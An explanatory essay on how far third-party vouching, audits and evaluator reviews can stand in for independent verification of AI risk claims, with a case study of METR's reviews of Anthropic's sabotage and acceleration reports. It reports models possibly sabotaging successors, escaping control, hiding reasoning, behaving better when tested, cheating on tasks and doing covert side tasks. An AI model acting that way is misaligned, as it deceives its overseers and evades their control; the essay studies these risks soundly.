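# Third-party vouching in place of independent verification of AI capability and risk claims

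## What it means to rely on a third party's word

Third-party vouching is the practice of asking people who cannot check a claim themselves to believe it because a known outsider stands behind it. Investors rely on it when they read audited accounts, and shoppers when they look for a safety mark on a kettle. In artificial intelligence, the practice has grown around developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Customers, insurers and governments act on developers' claims about those models, but developers keep much of the evidence private.

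Capability claims are a developer's statements about what its model can or cannot do, for example that it solves a certain share of a set of programming problems, or that it cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Risk claims are about how likely the developer's models are to cause harm, or how well its safeguards work.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats so that attackers cannot use it. Repeating a company's tests is also difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that it may take a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a great deal of time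 and computing power. Even then the results may differ, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators to see whether anyone could validate each one using only the information released with it. Using a six-field rubric for reproducibility, Chaudhury rated 21% of the claims, about 13, as directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

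The sample is small (Chaudhury presents it as a proof of concept), and a claim that nobody can check may still be true. But a larger study found a similar pattern. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards, which are documents published alongside AI models, and 24 HELM benchmark reports. Mahule used a looser test than Chaudhury's, whether the document supports the claim well, and 38.1% of the claims passed. Safety claims had the lowest pass rate, 26.3%.

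Better writing would fix the first two failures Chaudhury identifies but not the third, because even a perfect description of a private test doesn't give the reader a model to run it on. Third parties offer to fill that gap.

### Verification and vouching

Independent verification means checking a claim with evidence and methods that the claimant does not control. In vouching, a third party asks others to believe a claim on its word, without giving them enough evidence to check it. One piece of work can be both. If a laboratory runs its own tests on a model and finds that the developer's claim holds, it has verified the claim, but if it then publishes only a single sentence saying so, its readers have only its word. It therefore always matters both how the third party reached its view and how much of the grounds for that view it shared.

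Vouching takes several forms. The loosest is an endorsement, a statement of confidence tied to no fixed standard. In a review, an evaluator gives an opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Evaluators are outside bodies that test models or examine a developer's evidence, such as the non-profit METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Certification is a formal statement by an auditor or licensed body that a company meets a stated standard. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that an independent evaluation has to come before a certificate. A guarantee is a promise, such as an insurer makes, to pay if the claim proves false. The holder doesn't need to follow the insurer's reasoning, as long as the insurer can pay and money would make up for the loss.

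According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors do several kinds of work for its member companies, any of which might be called a "review." Some assessors re-run the developer's tests, and some use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Others examine whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures, such as whether a quiz on pathogens captures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor checks the developer's argument from test results to a conclusion about safety for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

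Re-running tests and reviewing methods on paper catch different mistakes. Assessors who re-run tests often find errors in the original set-up, or find that a small change to the prompt changes the score. The Forum concedes that a paper review of methods cannot catch such errors. A careful reviewer can therefore endorse a sound argument that relies on a faulty measurement.

### Four levels of assurance

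Most real audits combine the auditor's own checks with the company's word, in widely varying proportions. Brundage and colleagues propose describing this mixture with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much a reader must assume to trust the conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the reader must still assume | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
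| AAL-1, limited | One system for weeks or a few months, mostly from outside ("black-box" access), in several versions and with some filters off; a little private paperwork | The company's statements are true | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial inside ("gray-box") access for months; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
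| AAL-3, high | Full ("white-box") access to all models over several years; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with large investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several separately chosen audit teams | Nobody holds an unknown evasion technique or a flaw in long-studied cryptography | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with large investment |

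At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude after three weeks of testing that it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The testing would probably have caught any dangerous ability that standard tests can reveal, but it doesn't cover abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, systems the company never mentioned, or deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a long-running effort to hide something.

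The upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, address dishonesty. Even so, Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They describe AAL-4 in arms-control terms, as the sort of confirmation that two rival governments might need. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

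The scale measures how deeply an auditor looks, but an audit can also fail by looking in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. An auditor may test the well-guarded public product while the company runs a riskier version internally, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later by switching on a new tool. If an attacker steals the model itself, none of the public service's safeguards apply.

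Under the proposal, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive full audit reports, while the public might get a summary or a version with sensitive passages removed. An AAL-4 audit would give the auditor something close to proof, but the public would still be taking the auditor's word, though with much better reason to trust it.

Some of the scheme's authors work for bodies that test, audit or insure AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in audits becoming routine. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification schemes also rest on unexamined assumptions, which a dishonest developer can exploit. The third column of the table partly addresses this by making the assumptions visible.

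### How an outsider can judge a voucher

Someone who cannot check a claim has to judge the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could justifiably do this when two experts disagree. John Hardwig had argued that a novice's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a novice may lack those reasons and still have good reasons to think the expert has them.

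He listed five places to look. The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, and even without following the technical steps may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. The novice can count how many other experts agree, or ask what qualified people think of the expert, which is what a credential records. Interests and biases are a fourth source. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. (The gap need not mean that anyone shaded a result, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well. To a reader who sees only the published conclusions, the effect is much the same.)

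Goldman thought the fifth source, the expert's track record, might be the best. A novice cannot say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Novices can therefore confirm many past predictions without becoming astronomers, and infer that whoever made them has a method that works.

Goldman's list is somewhat less useful for judging claims about AI. His novice hears two experts argue, whereas a buyer of an AI system may hear from only one evaluator, invited by the developer. Evaluators' track records are also slow to build. An eclipse prediction can be checked on a known date, but a claim that a model poses low risk may never be clearly tested, and a year without disaster is weak evidence that the evaluator judged well. Capability claims are easier to check, because thousands of people find out what a model can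 do once it is on sale.

A little arithmetic gives these considerations a size. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, runs most simply in odds:

odds after endorsement = odds before × P(endorsement | claim true) ÷ P(endorsement | claim false)

The last term is the false pass rate, the share of false claims that a voucher endorses. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim, and a voucher endorses 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true, and the voucher endorses 760 true claims and 80 false ones. An endorsed claim is then true 760 times in 840, or about 90%. If the voucher instead endorsed 5% of false claims and still 95% of true ones, it would endorse only 10 false claims, and the reader's confidence in an endorsed claim would rise to 760 in 770, about 99%. A voucher who endorsed every claim would leave the reader's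 confidence at 80%.

A second, equally lenient voucher helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would endorse 722 of the 760 true claims and 32 of the 80 false claims that the first endorsed, raising the reader's confidence in a claim endorsed by both from about 90% to about 96%. A third independent voucher would raise it to about 98%, still slightly below what the single strict voucher achieved. If the second voucher merely repeats the first, all 840 claims pass again and confidence stays at about 90%, no matter how many more vouchers do the same.

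Goldman proved the general point. Write X(H) for "X believes H" and Y(H) for the same of Y. Learning that X believes H multiplies the odds on H by P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H). Learning that Y agrees multiplies them again, by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

If Y blindly follows X, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether H is true or false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. The ratio is still 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or may examine X's reasons critically and be ready to reject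 them.

An evaluator who runs fresh tests takes the first way, and one who reads another evaluator's report looking for holes takes the second. Many cases fall between copying and independence. If the second voucher in the example copies half the time and judges for itself otherwise, confidence goes to about 93%. Two evaluators can also share an error without contact if both work from the same documents and the developer left something out of them. Goldman similarly remarked that two experts in a field often draw on the same third person even when neither influences the other.

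In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he argues that the non-independence principle is not true in general, that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours fail to support it. One reason to doubt the principle is that a follower who chose carefully whom to follow has in effect appraised the leader, and that appraisal, like the credentials on Goldman's list, may tell a novice something about the leader's reliability. But it is evidence about the first voucher, and it should influence a reader only to the extent that the follower could tell good vouchers from bad. The arithmetic above assumes that the reader already knows the first voucher's error rates, in which case a pure copy adds nothing.

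### Why a certifier may reveal little

A commercial certifier chooses how much to disclose, and economists have found that it may profit from disclosing very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers do not, and a certifier can discover the quality and decide what to publish. Lizzeri showed that, in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

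*The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023), a later paper, explains the mechanism more clearly, and an invented example illustrates it. Three sellers have goods worth 20, 60 and 100 to buyers. Buyers assume the worst of anything without a certificate, so an uncertified good sells for 20. Suppose the certifier publishes exact values and charges everyone the same fee. The middle seller gains 40 from a certificate and the best seller gains 80, so the certifier can collect 80 by charging both sellers 40 or only the best seller 80. Suppose instead that it gives all three the same certificate, which doesn't help buyers tell the goods apart. Buyers now pay the average value, 60, for any certified good. Each seller gains 40 from the certificate and will pay just under 40 for it, so the certifier collects nearly 120.

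No one lies in this example. The certificate is accurate, all the sellers buy it because going without looks bad, and buyers pay a price that is right on average. But the flat fee reduces disclosure. If the certifier could charge 0, 40 and 80 according to the result, it could publish everything and still collect 120. This is a problem for regulators, who have proposed flat fees to stop certifiers from inflating grades. Pollrich and Strausz show that in this kind of market a flat fee reduces transparency without changing the certifier's maximum profit or the efficiency of trade.

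Pass/fail labels of this kind are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on the subject, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, typically keep exact test results confidential. The paper contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances, which gives each appliance's energy use and expected cost.

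The certifier's leverage in Lizzeri's model depends on buyers assuming the worst of a seller without a certificate, and few AI customers now treat an unaudited developer that way. The assumption fits better where a certificate is a condition of doing business. Lizzeri's buyers lose nothing on average from a vague certificate, because the price accounts for the risk of getting a bad good. But the people a dangerous AI model harms may never have bought anything, so the average quality of certified models is little help to them. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but this requires buyers who reward the more informative certifier, and developers who choose their own certifier may prefer a more forgiving one.

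### What to ask about any voucher

How much a third party's word is worth depends first on what it saw. An evaluator may have used the model, read the developer's own report about it, or read a version of that report with passages missing. The less the evaluator saw, the more often it is likely to approve false claims.

The value of an endorsement also depends on who chose and paid the voucher. If a developer approaches three independent vouchers, each with the 40% false pass rate of the lenient voucher above, and publishes any endorsement it gets, at least one will endorse a false claim about 78% of the time. A reader who was 80% sure of the claim and sees one endorsement, unaware that the developer approached two other vouchers, will think he should now be 90% sure, when he should be only about 84% sure. Who pays also affects what a reader can infer from a missing endorsement. Stahl and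 Strausz (2017) show that when sellers buy certification, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide, but when buyers commission it, they can infer nothing about quality from its absence.

The third question is what the vouching party loses if the claim proves false. An insurer loses money, and an evaluator may lose its reputation if someone finds out.

It also matters whether the voucher is free to refuse and to say publicly that it refused. If the same lenient voucher declines to endorse a claim, the reader's confidence in the claim should fall from 80% to 25%, so its refusal is far more informative than its approval. Readers lose that information if the evaluator's contract lets the developer decide what becomes public.

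Finally, the risk of relying on a third party depends on who else relies on it. If a hundred companies each accept one evaluator's word, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that evaluator's judgment, and if the evaluator is wrong, all hundred are wrong at the same time. Because of this correlated exposure, an insurer that can absorb scattered losses may be unable to absorb losses that occur together.

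## METR's reports on Anthropic, October 2025 to November 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures how well AI systems work without human help and examines developers' arguments about danger. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of risk claims by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and one longer investigation into how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Because METR had different amounts of access each time, the series gives some idea of how much its endorsement is worth.

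METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to *Updates*, METR's running list of publications. Some people thought of it as an auditor because it had tested GPT-4 and Claude earlier that year. Its staff replied in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that the early work was informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic give it access to their models and free use of them.

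### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, commits the company to writing a full argument about the risk of models pursuing harmful goals once its models pass a certain level of ability. No Claude model had passed that level by 2025, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began, posed a very low but not completely negligible "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

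They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. They also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

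METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what METR saw. From 20 August, its staff had the complete report, including the passages Anthropic planned to remove, and a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. They also saw sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below an internal autonomy threshold.

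METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, and another was that METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance Anthropic's own staff had seen.

On the checklist, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers read this text for signs of bad intent, but a model penalised in training for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

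METR also wanted to compare the answers with accounts from employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", which measure how much more computation an older method would have needed to match a new model. Those estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models.

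METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests could in theory miss a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Opus 4 never wrote down. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

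Readers could check much of this argument themselves. Anthropic published most of its evidence and marked each removed passage where it occurred, and METR judged the removals justified. The only removals that mattered to METR's assessment were the effective-compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. But readers could not check whether the data behind the published account were complete, and METR had the same problem to a lesser degree. It warned on publication that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level also relies on good faith.

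### Two reviews of claims about Claude Opus 4.6

By March 2026 METR was reviewing a more capable model and finding weaker arguments. Anthropic claimed there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable catastrophic outcomes. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the complete text, including five passages missing from the public version, as well as another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

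METR again agreed with the conclusion but had two major objections to the reasoning. The first was that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to show that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved better because of it. METR also pointed to misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that the alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, but METR marked its own view as "uncertain".

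METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

Publicly observable evidence partly made up for these gaps. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability. This is useful evidence about capability, but it is less relevant to several of the eight routes to sabotage in the report, because they involve work inside AI companies, where the public would not see an incident.

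Anthropic published results in which Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive and slightly more worried about uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

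Further information from Anthropic persuaded METR to downgrade its concern about whether the training tasks rewarded power-seeking from a significant issue to a minor one. Readers who trusted METR's verdict were therefore relying, in small part, on an exchange of messages that Anthropic's report did not reflect. The five removed passages mattered less. METR thought that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, though it believed Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

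In May, METR distinguished more sharply between its view of a conclusion and its view of the argument for it. Anthropic had claimed that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The argument depended on another staff survey, which had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that METR distrusted. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of it.

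METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate any key field, as did the absence of public reports of the model doing so. METR again had access to some private material, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

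The additional evidence was mostly public, so a careful outsider could have reached METR's conclusion without trusting Anthropic. But outsiders can do this only for models they can use, and by the summer Anthropic had stronger models that it had not released.

### Agreement without much confidence

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. METR's review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October.

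METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. It based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher level of risk. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

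This time, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could check the stated reasoning but would probably have overestimated the monitoring. METR also had some direct knowledge of these systems, because in March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

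A judgement that risk is low because capabilities are limited holds only while they stay limited. Sixteen days later, METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic was extending those capabilities.

### The acceleration report of 5 November 2026

Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still.)

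In its August report, Anthropic did not think it had reached the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

Published figures already gave some reason for doubt. In a July note listed in METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were probably making individual researchers more than twice as productive. But a company whose researchers are twice as productive may not progress twice as fast, because it also needs computing power for their experiments.

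METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's own summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows that they had much greater access than in any of the earlier reviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers. They also saw historical data on the efficiency of training methods, the computing power used in each area, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

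METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The topics, agreed in advance, were broad but left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believed they were the two people at Anthropic who knew most about measuring this kind of acceleration.

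The central public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the best score among Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider than statistical noise alone would give. According to the German translation of the report published in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually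 slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further very recently and the index has sometimes understated real-world gains.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them and seldom contributed entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

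METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the informal polls behind this figure very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

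A reader of the public version can examine much less than METR could.

| Question | METR's conclusion | What the public version offers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are capabilities improving? | About 2 times the earlier pace | The benchmark trend, with points for unreleased models |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | About 80%, very uncertain | Some interview remarks, staff polls and the timing; Rodriguez notes that most of the reasoning is missing |
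| Will anything slow progress in the next 12 months? | No significant bottleneck seen, but METR is not confident | The conclusion; according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks |

Even the benchmark trend depends on private data. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos, a particularly large model, brought a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Scores for unreleased models make that argument harder to defend. They are also why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before with Haiku 5.5.

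The scores and the index were Anthropic's, and its staff helped with the analysis, so METR did not independently verify the claim. METR did repeat the calculation with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave about a twofold speed-up.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez considers this the strongest objection. In the invented example above, if 5 of the 19 points came from a single jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's own estimate from the real scores was also 1.4, which is below METR's confidence interval for the index but inside the wider range that METR said would not surprise it.

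Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. METR also wrote that the removed evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may well be right, but Ord cannot examine that evidence, and anyone persuaded by Ord's reading of the public scores has only METR's word that the removed evidence outweighs it.

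Some outside checking is still possible. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Tadepalli's work is much stronger evidence for a speed-up than for the 80% figure, which depends on what happened inside the company.

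That figure affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the threshold concerns the speed-up caused by AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, on a simple reading AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, just below the threshold. A small increase in either number would put it above the threshold.

### What the public risk report left out

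The same day, METR published a separate review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report. METR staff had read the public and private versions, along with other non-public data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

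Rodriguez gives the clearest example. Anthropic had stated publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was literally true, but a reader who knew only that the figure was below 2 could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that it was within measurement error of Anthropic's own threshold. METR caught this because it had the private document, and readers could not have discovered it from the public one.

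Anthropic then changed its position in the paperwork for its stock-market listing, though accounts of the change differ. Rodriguez writes that the company now says it has crossed the threshold, based on current progress and what it expects of its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic stated that it may soon reach the threshold but has not yet identified any current model as exceeding it. It also says Anthropic admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise significant acceleration. That admission supports METR's finding that the August report understated the trend, but doesn't settle whether the understatement was deliberate.

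### The dispute over the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its high-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

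METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public would therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considered ideal for such important questions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. McCandlish also said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, many of which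 matched McCandlish's own.

The removed details would probably help rivals. METR had data on training efficiency, the allocation of computing power, and which parts of research AI was speeding up. A competitor could use this information to decide where to put its own effort. METR accepted a similar argument about effective compute in the 2025 review. The public version already shows that heavy use of AI in research pays off, but rivals would need the redacted details to use it as a roadmap.

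McCandlish's claim about independence also holds up, within limits. METR published several conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that its August report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic could not remove them. But METR was not free to show why it held those conclusions.

Anthropic would have had a commercial motive to remove this material even if it posed no danger, and readers cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for commercial reasons. The March review was better in this respect because Anthropic labelled each of the five redactions with a reason and METR assessed them one by one. METR thought that one label should be broader and that Anthropic could release part of another redaction. Anthropic removed so many passages in November that a similar check by someone outside both organisations would probably find some it could restore.

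Even if every cut was right, McCandlish's argument justifies withholding the evidence from the public and rival developers, but not from a government body or a second evaluator bound to secrecy. Either could test METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary. McCandlish supports wider access for evaluators in general and describes the METR project as separate from Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded third-party evaluators. If such evaluators could read the full November report and publish whether they agree, readers such as Ord, who cannot see the evidence, would have a second judgement on it.

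Some of METR's assessments depend less on hidden evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents would escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about what makes research faster is more useful to a competitor than evidence about whether agents can evade monitoring.

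### What the record shows about METR's false pass rate

METR's repeated criticisms of Anthropic show that it reads critically. It rejected the argument in the May report, doubted the company's monitoring in October and contradicted its account of acceleration in November. METR also seems to change its views in response to evidence. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and by METR's account most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data, though some disagreement remained.

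But in the four reviews that ended in a verdict on whether catastrophic risk was low, METR agreed every time. Only false claims count towards a false pass rate, and nobody has shown that any of these four conclusions was false, so the reviews provide almost no evidence about the rate. The lenient and strict vouchers in the earlier example both endorsed 95% of true claims. If all four claims were true, each voucher would have an 81% chance of endorsing all of them, and the results would not help tell the two apart.

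A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that Anthropic and METR estimated the risk correctly. If they believed the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year and it was really 10%, a year without one would still be 90% likely, compared with 99% if they were right. Someone who began 80% sure of the lower figure would be about 81% sure after such a year. Two of METR's four reviews concerned Opus 4.6, so the reviews are not four separate tests of its judgement.

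Smaller claims provide a little more evidence. METR's questions led Anthropic to withdraw its assurance about training pressure on the chain of thought. METR also found the miscounted survey answer, published the doubts about the SHADE-Arena results, and spotted the understated acceleration. These cases show that METR can catch honest mistakes and misleading summaries when it has enough access. But an error that nobody found would look like a true claim in the record, so counting the errors METR caught cannot show what share it missed.

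The best direct evidence about METR's false pass rate comes from its own statements about its methods. In 2025 it did not think its review would withstand a developer acting in bad faith, and in October 2026 it was not confident that it would detect a higher level of risk. Both statements are reasons to suspect that the rate could be high for the largest claims, at least when they are false because someone is hiding something. METR's candour makes its account of these limits more trustworthy, but does not make its reviews more reliable.

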